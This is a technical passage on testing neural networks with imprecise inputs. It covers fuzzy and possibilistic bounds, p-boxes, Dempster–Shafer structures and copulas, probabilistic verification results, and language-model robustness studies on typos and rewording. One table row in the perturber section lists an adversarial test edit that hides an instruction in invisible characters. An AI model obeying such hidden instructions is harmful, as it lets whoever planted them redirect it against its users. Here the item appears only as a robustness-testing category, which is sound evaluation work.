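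$$\rho = \min_{x \text{ fails}} \; \max_i \frac{|x_i - c_i|}{w_i}, \qquad \text{possibility of failure} = \max(0,\; 1 - \rho).$$

With the better sensor, $\rho$ is $1.5/1.2 = 1.25$, and any value of 1 or more means a possibility of zero. The useful information here is in the spreads, so a plain box with sides of different lengths would also have shown that the alarm is impossible. The grades matter when a failure lies inside the box, because they let the tester distinguish a failure that needs extreme readings from one close to the nominal values.

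### Finished models and models with fuzziness built in

Like the calculations above, the method in *Generating Fuzzy Classification Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Ishibuchi and Nii, 1997) leaves the trained network unchanged. Ishibuchi and Nii fed a trained classifier fuzzy sets such as "small" and "large" in place of numbers and calculated its outputs as fuzzy numbers. By comparing the outputs for the different classes, they obtained rules such as "if the first input is small and the second is large, the class is 2", each with a grade of certainty. The method is useful for testing because an expert can read such a rule and object to it. When excess fuzziness makes the outputs too wide, they overlap and leave the comparison undecided. Nii and colleagues tried their subdivision methods on this kind of rule extraction.

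Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, points out that input uncertainty can be used with any black-box system, because the tester can draw samples from the uncertain input and run the system on each one. This requires no access to the weights, but random sampling can miss rare failures.

Other researchers built imprecision into the model. In *Learning Algorithms of Neural Networks for Interval-Valued Data*, Omae, Fujioka and colleagues (1991) trained a network with five hidden neurons to separate two groups of boxes, which are inputs with an interval for each feature. They computed the network's output range for each box, using the arithmetic now known in neural-network verification as interval bound propagation, and adjusted the weights to reduce the largest error in that range. The trained network classified all six boxes correctly,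 with outputs of at least 0.96 for one group and at most 0.02 for the other.

For comparison, Omae and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the four corners of each box. It classified every corner correctly but misclassified parts of some boxes, so testing only the corners would have missed these errors. Adding midpoints would help, but a box with $n$ inputs would need $3^n$ test points, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

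They also tried data in which boxes from different groups overlapped, so no network could classify everything correctly. On this data, training on the largest error alone gave a less suitable boundary than weighting the largest and smallest errors equally, as far as they could judge from the plots.

*Neural networks that learn from fuzzy if-then rules* (Ishibuchi, Fujioka and Tanaka, 1993) extended this kind of training to fuzzy inputs and fuzzy targets, and showed on simple examples that a network could learn from an expert's rules as well as from measurements. *Fuzzy Neural Networks with Fuzzy Weights* (Ishibuchi, Okada and Tanaka, 1993) made the weights fuzzy instead. Its network takes precise numbers and returns a fuzzy one, so the output reflects imprecision in the model rather than in the input.

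Fuzzy inference systems work from rules such as "if the temperature is high, open the valve". Most treat each input reading as exact, but a noisy reading can instead be turned into a fuzzy set, typically a bell curve, according to *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (2019). For example, suppose membership in "high" rises evenly from 0 at 20 degrees to 1 at 30. An exact reading of 22 satisfies "high" to degree 0.2. If the system instead treats the reading as the triangular fuzzy number $(20, 22, 24)$ and takes the highest point where the two shapes overlap, the degree rises to about 0.33.

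*Recommendations on Designing Practical Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Systems* (2019) compares representing a reading as a fuzzy number to filtering it before the rules use it, and cites applications in which this improved performance. It recommends considering fuzzy inputs only when measurements are very noisy, and otherwise starting with exact readings because they are simpler. It suggests fuzzy sets whose membership grades are ranges when the character of the noise changes over time. These choices change how the system responds, so a tester still has to check the finished system with its fuzzy inputs.

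A recent example comes from engineering. Singh, Padmanabha and colleagues (2026), in *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification*, model rubber-like materials whose measured stresses are noisy. They first train a network to predict the average stored energy for each deformation, from which they calculate the stress. Two copies of this network then learn a lower and an upper energy, with a penalty whenever a measured stress falls outside the resulting limits. These three networks make up the interval version. The fuzzy version blends them, so that at level $\alpha$

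$$\text{lower}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\text{lower} + \alpha\,\text{mean}, \qquad \text{upper}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\text{upper} + \alpha\,\text{mean}.$$

The deformation itself stays precise, so the method does not test a model on fuzzy inputs.

Singh and colleagues trained on 500 deformations, calculating the stresses from a known formula and adding random errors with a standard deviation of 10%. They tested on 1,000 stretches of up to 40% in either direction, some beyond the 20% limit used for the training data. The limits enclosed the noisy stresses in both sets and widened when the noise grew. This is encouraging, but the data were synthetic and the limits are not guaranteed bounds. The training penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, and the simulated noise is unbounded, so no finite limits could contain every future measurement.

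They also used the three energies in a simulation of a stretched cube. The upper energy gave higher stresses than the mean energy, and the lower energy gave lower stresses. They did not test whether these three runs capture the full range of results.

### Where the membership function comes from

Critics often object, with some justification, that membership functions are arbitrary. Nobody measured that 2.75 is possible to degree 0.25, and a different curve would have given a different answer. However, the verdict "impossible" depends only on where membership reaches zero, and that limit can come from the manufacturer's maximum error, as it does for a range. A bell curve never reaches zero, so a tester who uses one can't rule anything out without cutting it off.

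The slopes can also be justified. *Probability-Possibility Transformations, Triangular Fuzzy Sets, and Probabilistic Inequalities* (Dubois, Foulloy, Mauris and colleagues, 2004) treats a possibility distribution as shorthand for a family of probability distributions. For a single sensor, suppose the true value has a symmetric distribution between 1 and 3 whose density never increases with distance from 2. The uniform distribution puts the most probability far from the centre, and under it the value lies outside $[1+\alpha,\, 3-\alpha]$ with probability exactly $\alpha$. Under any other distribution in the family, that probability is at most $\alpha$. The cut at level 0.25, from 1.25 to 2.75, therefore contains the true value at least 75% of the time, whichever of these distributions is correct. The guarantee applies to each sensor separately, and the probability of an alarm can exceed 0.25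 if the two sensors' errors are linked.

A sensor that tends to stick at either end of its range violates the assumption. If the value is always either 1 or 3, it is never between 1.25 and 2.75. In the original description of the alarm, the sensors were uncalibrated, and "give or take 1" alone does not justify a triangular fuzzy number. Without more information, the right fuzzy number is the plain interval, and the possibility of an alarm is 1.

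Membership can also come from an analysis of measurement error, but it then has a different meaning. Duch's example is a cinema that admits people aged 16 or over and judges their age by eye. If someone looks 15 and the estimate could be off by up to 2 years, with all errors equally likely, the probability that they are 16 or over is 0.25. Duch uses this probability as the degree of membership. If "about 15" is instead a triangular possibility distribution, $(13, 15, 17)$, being 16 or over has possibility 0.5. Paul and colleagues rescale such a triangle to have area 1 and treat it as a probability density, which would give 0.125. A tester who reports a degree of membership therefore needs to say how it was calculated.

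Where calibration data exist, a tester can check the curve against them. Singh and colleagues counted the share of noisy stresses that fell inside each of their cuts. The share approached 100% at the widest cut, but cuts halfway to the mean left out a noticeable part of the data. The same count works for a sensor. If fewer than 75% of the true values lie between 1.25 and 2.75, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the triangle is too narrow.

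## Inputs whose probabilities are only partly known

Counting how often a sensor's true value falls inside an interval gives the tester part of that value's probability distribution. With the whole distribution, the tester could calculate how likely a failure is, instead of only whether it can happen. Most testers have only part of it, but they can still calculate a lower and an upper limit on the probability of failure from what they know, without filling in the rest with convenient assumptions.

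### When the distribution is known

The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling: drawing inputs from the distribution, running the model on each and counting the results. The typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

For some networks a formula can replace the samples. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, give exact results for a multilayer perceptron, the plain kind of layered network, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The inputs must follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), though they may be correlated. Multiplying normal inputs by weights and adding them up gives another normal value, so each ReLU receives a value $W$ with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its average output is

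$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, W)] = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. This formula was already known. Thompson and McCrory add an exact expression for the average product of two neurons' outputs, which the variance of the network's output depends on. Earlier work had expressed it as an infinite series.

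Suppose the readings in the two-sensor alarm are independent and normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The difference between them has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71, and each neuron outputs 0.28 on average. The score has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.43. From the score's mean and standard deviation alone, the tester can conclude only that the probability of an alarm is at most about 17%. The actual probability is 3.4%, so a tester who cares about rare failures needs more than a mean and a variance.

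Thompson and McCrory checked their formulas on a network with 12 hidden neurons that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries from two measurements. The typical gap between the sampled and the exact mean fell from 0.0022 with 1,000 samples to 0.00007 with a million. With more hidden layers, the values that reach the second layer are no longer normally distributed, so the formulas are only approximate.

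*Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) follows the whole distribution through any number of layers, as its Fourier transform. The paper describes the ReLU step as exact. However, its last step multiplies the transforms of separate neurons, which is correct only if the neurons are independent. The alarm's two neurons are not independent, since one always outputs 0 when the other is positive. If both readings are uniform between 1 and 3, treating the neurons as independent would put the probability of an alarm at about 12.7%, about twice the true figure of 6.25%.

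Splitting the input space into boxes instead gives guaranteed limits on the probability that a network is safe. If a verifier proves that boxes with a total probability of 90% are safe and boxes with 4% are unsafe, that probability is between 90% and 96%. The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) always splits the most probable undecided box next. It uses samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to place the cuts, and CROWN to check the pieces. It was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) tested three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks on uniformly distributed inputs. Within an hour, its method narrowed the rate of violations to a margin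 below 0.7%, while an earlier exact method needed at least four hours.

### What a wrong guess can do

All these results depend on the distribution that goes in. For the alarm, "2, give or take 1" fits many distributions. With independent sensors, three guesses give very different answers:

| Assumed distribution of each reading | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1/3 | 0.15% |
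| Uniform from 1 to 3 | 6.25% |
| Always 1 or 3, equally likely | 50% |

More samples would not help a tester who had picked the wrong row.

Assuming that the inputs are independent is also a guess. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) bounds the probability that one output of a small two-input network is at least 2. In one calculation, the upper limit was 20% for independent inputs and 59% when any dependence was allowed. Sensors that share a power supply or sit in the same hot room can easily err together, so a tester needs a reason to use the lower limit.

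### P-boxes, Dempster–Shafer structures and copulas

A cumulative distribution function $F(x)$ gives the probability that a value is at most $x$. A p-box is a pair of such functions, and it stands for every distribution that lies between them:

$$\underline{F}(x) \le F(x) \le \overline{F}(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

For example, suppose an error is normal with standard deviation 1, but its mean could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The probability that the error is 0 or less is then between 0.16 (if the mean is 1) and 0.50 (if the mean is 0), and these are the values of the p-box's two curves at $x = 0$. An interval is the extreme case of a p-box, in which the range is known but nothing is known about the probabilities within it.

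P-boxes and fuzzy numbers don't carry the same information. Read as a family of distributions, the triangular number $(1, 2, 3)$ requires the reading to lie between 1.5 and 2.5 at least half the time. The p-box made from that triangle also allows a sensor whose readings are never in this range, with half of them spread evenly from 1 to 1.5 and half from 2.5 to 3. *Possibilistic Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (Hose, 2022) gives a similar example. *Dependent Possibilistic Arithmetic Using Copulas* (Gray, Hose and colleagues, 2021) says that p-boxes give tight limits in the tails of a distribution and possibility distributions give them in the middle, so using both can narrow the result.

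A Dempster–Shafer structure is easier to compute with. It is a list of intervals with weights that add up to 1. Each weight is the probability assigned to its interval as a whole, with no assumption about how that probability is spread inside the interval. For example, suppose a sensor reads 2 and is accurate to within 0.2 half the time, to within 0.5 30% of the time, and to within 1 the remaining 20%. The structure is then [1.8, 2.2] with weight 0.5, [1.5, 2.5] with weight 0.3 and [1, 3] with weight 0.2.

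The belief in a set $S$ adds up the weights of the intervals that lie entirely inside it, and the plausibility adds up those that overlap it at all:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(S) = \sum_{t \subseteq S} w(t) \;\le\; P(S) \;\le\; \sum_{t \cap S \neq \emptyset} w(t) = \mathrm{Pl}(S).$$

The belief that the true value is at most 2.5 is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the plausibility is 1. The belief that it is at least 2.4 is 0, because no interval lies wholly above 2.4, and the plausibility is 0.5. To turn a p-box into such a list, the tester encloses its curves in staircases and takes one interval from each step. This makes the description slightly wider, but it still includes every distribution in the p-box.

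Neither description covers how two inputs vary together. A copula does. By a theorem of the mathematician Abe Sklar, any joint distribution of two values can be written as

$$P(X \le x,\; Y \le y) = C\big(F_X(x),\, F_Y(y)\big),$$

where the copula $C$ holds all the information about dependence. Take the event that both sensors are in the lowest quarter of their distributions. If they are independent, $C(u, v) = uv$ and the probability is 1/16. Under perfect dependence, where one rises exactly as the other does, $C(u, v) = \min(u, v)$ and the probability is 1/4. If one falls as the other rises, $C(u, v) = \max(u + v - 1, 0)$, which gives 0. Every other copula lies between these last two, so they are the limits to use when nothing is known about the dependence.

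### Goubault and Putot's method

Goubault and Putot combine Dempster–Shafer structures with the zonotopes used for plain ranges. They replace each input's p-box with weighted intervals, then form every combination of one interval per input and multiply the weights, which assumes that the inputs are independent. Each combination is a box, which they pass through the network as a zonotope to preserve the links between the neurons' values. The lower limit on the probability of failure is the total weight of the boxes whose outputs all fail, and the upper limit is the total weight of the boxes where at least some output might fail.

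In the alarm example, we can cut each sensor's uniform distribution into ten intervals of width 0.2, each with weight 0.1. Pairing the two sensors' intervals gives 100 boxes, each with weight 0.01. In two of these boxes, one reading is below 1.2 and the other above 2.8, so the score is at least 1.6 and the alarm is certain. In ten more, an alarm is possible but not certain. The probability of an alarm is therefore between 2% and 12%. With 100 intervals per sensor, the limits narrow to 6.00% and 7.02%, and the true value is 6.25%, but the number of boxes rises to 10,000.

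Keeping each box of inputs whole matters more than dividing the inputs finely. Goubault and Putot also tried a version that gives every neuron its own Dempster–Shafer structure and so loses most of the dependence between neurons. In their running example, with independent uniform inputs and 1,000 intervals per input, the true probability that the output is at least 2 is 25%. This version bounded it between 6.2% and 50.2%, while the zonotope version bounded it between 25.0% and 25.1% in about the same time.

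They then compared the method with ProbStar, a 2023 tool, on ACAS Xu. The test covers cases where the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The network scores five possible instructions and recommends the one with the lowest score. A failure means that "clear of conflict" gets the highest score. Each of the five inputs had a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations. The method used between 5 and 80 intervals per input, or 600,000 boxes in all. The table shows five of the nine networks, with run times in seconds in brackets.

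| Network | Goubault and Putot | ProbStar, fast setting | ProbStar, slow setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 2.0% (46) | 0.0003 to 5.3% (207) | 0.002% (1,424) |
| 2-2 | 0.4 to 8.1% (48) | 2.0 to 9.4% (299) | 3.5% (2,103) |
| 3-1 | 1.7 to 8.8% (44) | 3.1 to 7.3% (203) | 4.5% (1,086) |
| 3-7 | 0.006 to 13.6% (44) | 0.2 to 7.5% (331) | 0.4% (2,598) |
| 5-3 | 0 to 3.9% (40) | 0 to 3.3% (140) | almost 0 (419) |

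Goubault and Putot's method was 3.5 to 10 times as fast as ProbStar's fast setting. ProbStar's developers measured its times on a slightly stronger computer, using up to eight cores, so the advantage on equal hardware is probably larger. Neither method was clearly more precise. Goubault and Putot's range was narrower for three of the nine networks and wider for six, although its upper limit was lower for five of the nine.

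Goubault and Putot's method gives guaranteed limits, whereas ProbStar only estimates its probabilities. In a separate test with network 1-7, ProbStar's fast setting gave a range from 98.01% to 98.04%. Its slow setting gave 97.7%, which is outside that range. Goubault and Putot's method returned exactly 100% in a quarter of a second.

The limits are still loose for rare failures. The upper limit of 2.0% for network 1-6 is about a thousand times ProbStar's estimate, and is too high to show that failures are rarer than one in 10,000. Goubault and Putot chose the number of intervals for each input by hand, but they also wrote a simple program that starts with one interval per input and adds more where the result is most sensitive. For network 1-6, the program took 112 seconds and reached an upper limit of 2.8%.

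The method did better against ProbStar on networks that steer a landing rocket. In four tests, it was 6 to 26 times as fast as ProbStar's fast setting. Its upper limit was at most about half as high in three of the tests and just over a third as high in the fourth. But as with splitting plain ranges, every input that needs more than one interval multiplies the number of boxes, so the method can't handle inputs as large as images.

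### Uncertain weights and uncertain dependence

Multiplying the weights requires independent inputs. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda drop this requirement in their seminar slides *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* by taking the weight of each combination from a known copula. They return to intervals but record how each layer changes the copula. In the running example with 1,000 intervals, this narrowed the range from 6.2–50.2% to 24.8–25.2%, nearly as narrow as with zonotopes, but the calculation took about twice as long. But with only ten intervals and normal inputs, the upper limit was 98%, compared with 27% when they ignored the copula. They also applied the method to networks that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. One scenario requires one train to be ahead of the other, so the two positions cannot be independent.

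A tester who doesn't know how the inputs depend on each other can't specify a single copula. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) instead uses an imprecise copula, a pair of functions that bound the unknown copula. It also allows the weights in a Dempster–Shafer structure to be ranges, which makes it an interval belief structure.

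Suppose the sensor with varying accuracy is accurate to within 0.2 between 40% and 60% of the time, to within 0.5 between 20% and 40%, and to within 1 between 10% and 30%. The highest probability that the true value is at least 2.4 is the largest total weight the two wider intervals can have. Their upper limits total 0.7, but the narrow interval must have at least 0.4, so the wider two can have at most 0.6 between them. The plausibility therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6. By the same reasoning, the belief that the value is at most 2.5 falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

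The method passes both the weights and the copula bounds through each layer. ReLU complicates this because it turns all negative values into 0, which concentrates probability there, and a copula isn't well defined below such a concentration. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues merge every interval that touches or extends below 0 into one, which keeps the result sound but discards detail. The belief and plausibility of the final output give limits that hold for every distribution and every dependence the tester has allowed.

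The paper contains no experiments and leaves the implementation to future work. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and the number of intervals grows exponentially with the number of layers. With ten intervals for each of 50 neurons, the copula would need a grid of $10^{50}$ cells. The authors expect to have to merge intervals to keep the calculation manageable, but each merger widens the limits.

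### The alarm with unknown dependence

The alarm example can be solved by hand. Suppose calibration has shown that each sensor is uniform between 1 and 3, but nobody has checked whether the two are independent. If they are, the probability of an alarm is 1/16, or 0.0625, as in the sampling test.

The lowest possible probability is 0. If the sensors always agree, so that $x_2 = x_1$, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each still uniform, but the score is always 0.

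For the highest, note that two readings can differ by 1.5 only if one is at most 1.5 and the other at least 2.5. The first sensor is in one of those two end regions half the time, so no dependence can push the probability above 0.5. The following arrangement reaches it:

$$x_2 = \begin{cases} x_1 + 1.5 & \text{if } 1 \le x_1 \le 1.5, \\ x_1 & \text{if } 1.5 < x_1 < 2.5, \\ x_1 - 1.5 & \text{if } 2.5 \le x_1 \le 3. \end{cases}$$

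It swaps the two end regions and leaves the middle unchanged, so the second sensor's reading is also uniform. Whenever the first reading is in an end region, the score is exactly 1.5 and the alarm sounds.

A tester who tried only the textbook cases would miss this. The probability that the readings differ by at least 1.5 is 0 under perfect dependence and 0.0625 under independence. Under opposite dependence, $x_2 = 4 - x_1$, it is 0.25, because the readings differ by that much only when the first is at most 1.25 or at least 2.75.

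Measuring the correlation wouldn't determine how often the alarm sounds either. If the sensors follow the swapping arrangement on 16 of every 27 occasions, chosen at random, and agree on the other 11, their correlation is exactly zero. But the alarm sounds 8/27 of the time (about 30%), almost five times as often as with independent sensors.

The possibility of 0.25 from the fuzzy calculation is not an upper limit on the probability of an alarm. The triangle $(1, 2, 3)$ represents a family of distributions that includes the uniform distribution, and with a uniform sensor in the swapping arrangement, the alarm sounds 50% of the time.

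The error comes from taking the minimum of the two memberships. Each sensor is outside its cut, from 1.25 to 2.75, a quarter of the time, and an alarm requires at least one sensor to be at or beyond the edge of its cut. The minimum rule is safe if both sensors leave their cuts at the same times, but in the swapping arrangement they leave at different times. When the first reading is between 1 and 1.25, the second is still inside its cut, between 2.5 and 2.75. When the first is between 1.25 and 1.5, the second is above 2.75. At least one sensor is therefore outside its cut half the time.

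Hose and Hanss (2019), in *Possibilistic calculus as a conservative counterpart to probabilistic calculus*, introduced the correction. For $m$ inputs with unknown dependence, the joint possibility becomes

$$\pi(x_1, \dots, x_m) = \min\!\left(1,\; m \cdot \min_i \pi_i(x_i)\right).$$

Hose later gave a proof and pointed out that the rule matches Bonferroni's method in statistics, which multiplies the smallest of several p-values by their number. Gray and colleagues list it beside the original rule and one for independent inputs. For the alarm, where the smaller membership is 0.25, the three rules give:

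| What the tester assumes | Rule for two inputs | Possibility of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original minimum rule | $\min$ | 0.25 |
| Independent sensors | $1 - (1 - \min)^2$ | 0.4375 |
| Unknown dependence | $\min(1,\, 2\min)$ | 0.5 |

The last figure is exactly the highest probability possible with the uniform sensors. The figure for independent sensors is safe but seven times the true probability of 0.0625, because one stray reading does not set off the alarm unless the other is far off in the opposite direction.

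The minimum rule can fail even when the inputs are independent. If two sensors have independent, uniformly distributed errors, the probability that at least one is off by 0.75 or more is $1 - 0.75^2 = 0.4375$. The minimum rule gives this event a lower possibility, at most 0.25, which is reached when the other reading is nominal. Hose accepts the minimum when a single expert has judged all the inputs together and already allowed for their dependence, though he doubts that experts often can.

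The corrected possibilities quickly become less informative as inputs are added. With 20 inputs of unknown dependence, any failure with an original possibility of 0.05 or more gets a possibility of 1, and the tester learns nothing from it. A possibility of zero stays zero under all three rules, so the better sensor from the fuzzy example still cannot set off the alarm, because its readings can never differ from the other sensor's by more than 1.2.

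## Typing errors, formatting and rewording in language-model prompts

Testers of language models edit a prompt in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged, run the model on each version and compare the answers. They use these noisy inputs because a carelessly typed question, unlike an imprecise sensor reading, has no lowest and highest possible value to calculate with. As with images, the size of a change doesn't show whether the meaning has changed.

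### Characters and tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model receives a number for each token rather than the letters. A typing error can break a familiar word into several rare fragments, so "explains" and "expkains" may reach the model as quite different sequences. Doubled spaces and curly quotation marks also change the tokens, although a reader hardly notices them.

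Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated this effect by keeping the text the same and changing only how it was split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one way, but its vocabulary allows others. "Probable", for instance, can be one token or "prob" followed by "able". They tested unusual splits on copies of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, saved at different stages of its training. In most layers, the resulting shift in the model's internal values shrank as training went on, so the model had partly learned that different tokens can spell the same word. But the shift never disappeared, and unusual splits still changed some answers, in a few cases from wrong to right.

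### Kinds of edit and the tools that apply them

With CheckList, a tool from 2020, testers make targeted text edits and control how these affect the meaning. TextAttack, from the same year, searches for edits that make the model fail. Tran, who reviews both, complains that researchers tend to write their own edits for each new study, so "typos" may mean different things in different papers.

Tran's library, perturber, is an attempt at a standard set of edits. Its 68 edits fall into 11 families, one of which is a control that returns the text unchanged. The table gives an example from each of the other ten.

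| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Words | "Which off the following" instead of "Which of the following" |
| Characters | A Cyrillic "а" in place of the identical Latin letter |
| Formatting | A line break in the middle of a sentence |
| JSON Schema | The same data fields in a different order |
| Normalization | "For example" instead of "e.g." |
| Padding | Quotation marks before and after the prompt |
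| Context | An opening sentence about how urgent the question is |
| Paraphrasing | The same question in legal language |
| Reasoning | The same task restated with a double negative |
| Adversarial | An instruction hidden in invisible characters |

The order of chained edits can change the result. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but removing the space first gives "Helloworld". Most edits give the same output every time, but a language model writes the paraphrases and some other rewordings, so these can vary between runs. Tran advises against using eight of the edits in robustness tests because they change the task.

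### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026; revised October 2026) reports the broadest measurements, made by editing the questions of eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests that together cover general knowledge, science, common misconceptions, mathematics and logic (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA). The other two are HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

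The edits fall into four groups. Word-level edits include typos, split or merged words, extra spaces and the removal of common words such as "the". Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Prompt augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level edits and rejected five. Tran's judge gave word-level edits a much lower result, 74%, but it had to decide whether two texts meant the same, which is a stricter test.

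Three people also checked a sample of 840 questions and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, so most of the disagreements were probably over questions that the checkers thought the edit had spoiled. If so, a few per cent of the edited questions were unfair, which could explain part of the drops in accuracy below.

To separate hard questions from sensitivity to wording, Romanou and colleagues record $Y_{ij} = 1$ if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these results splits into two parts:

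$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(\bar{Y}_i)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}_i\big(\mathrm{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right. If the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, all the variance is item difficulty. If its success on a question depends on the version, some of the variance is prompt sensitivity. Take four questions in four versions:

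| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance across versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.25. The shares 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a variance of 0.125, and the last column averages 0.125. Prompt sensitivity therefore makes up half of the total variance, so the model's brittleness score is 50%. But the model scores 50% on every version, so a tester who compared only the averages would see no effect.

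In the real data, prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It accounted for more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty was the main source of variance on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

These scores are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. If a model answered B and C at random, the table could look the same even though the wording had no effect. Running the unedited question several times would show how much of the variation is due to chance. The score also depends on the choice of edits, since harsher edits would raise it for any model.

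### How far accuracy falls

The next table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues report the drop from the most damaging edit in each group, but the fourth column averages the drops from all six word-level edits.

| Model | Accuracy before edits | Word-level, worst | Word-level, average | Padding, worst | Augmentation, worst | Paraphrasing, worst |
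|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 3.2 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.32 | 5.5 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 2.5 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 2.7 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 3.8 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 5.8 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The worst word-level edit lowered scores by about twice as much as the average one, or more for some models. The worst edit for Claude Opus 4.5 was random runs of up to ten spaces. Typos lowered its score by 4.28 points, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19. The worst edit for GPT-5 was typos, and the default setting is heavy, with each word having a 50% chance of being selected. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may understate its ability. The difference between the two commercial models is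 uncertain anyway, because there were only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for the worst word-level drop runs from about 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from about 4 to 17 for GPT-5.

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, comes from putting quotation marks around the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. This roughly halved the model's accuracy, from 43.5% to 21.9%, and no other model in the table lost as much to a single edit. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not always help, and with them the same quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27.3 points. Pairs of edits could lower accuracy even more, by up to about 45% for Qwen3-8B on MMLU.

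Edits lower some models' scores more than others, so they can also change which model looks best. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including those where two adjacent models with similar scores swapped places. Romanou and colleagues also report the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same and 0.94 when two adjacent models out of six swap. It averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, which changed the order little, but only 0.63 for added line breaks.

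The most extreme result was in programming, where word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied errors from the prompts into their programs, such as "numbe r" for "number", and the programs no longer ran. Romanou and colleagues treat this as a failure to handle surface changes to the text, but it is debatable whether these edits preserved the meaning, because a space inside a variable name is an error in a programming language.

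### Short requests and French text

Short requests to an assistant give a model less text to work with. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small open-weight models on intent classification, matching a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" to one of a fixed list of actions. Its robustness test applied four kinds of edit to 500 voice-assistant requests that averaged about seven words each. The paper discusses the 28 models that scored above 30% on the original requests.

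Typos lowered these models' scores by between 1.3 and 25.9 points. Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Changing everything to lower case made a difference of 0.0 points for all 28 models. This result is suspicious, and the most likely explanation is that the requests contained few capitals to begin with.

Accuracy on the original requests did not predict how well a model handled typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy, 71.8%, and lost 11.7 points, while its successor Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3. A 1.3-point loss amounts to six or seven requests, and Ganesh and colleagues generated the typos only once, so a different model might lose the least with another set of typos. But the differences between models are too large to be due to chance alone.

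Longer texts often contain the same information more than once. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of the characters changed at most 3% of a small model's answers on medical cases, where several clues point to the same decision. The same rate of typos changed 28% of its answers on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

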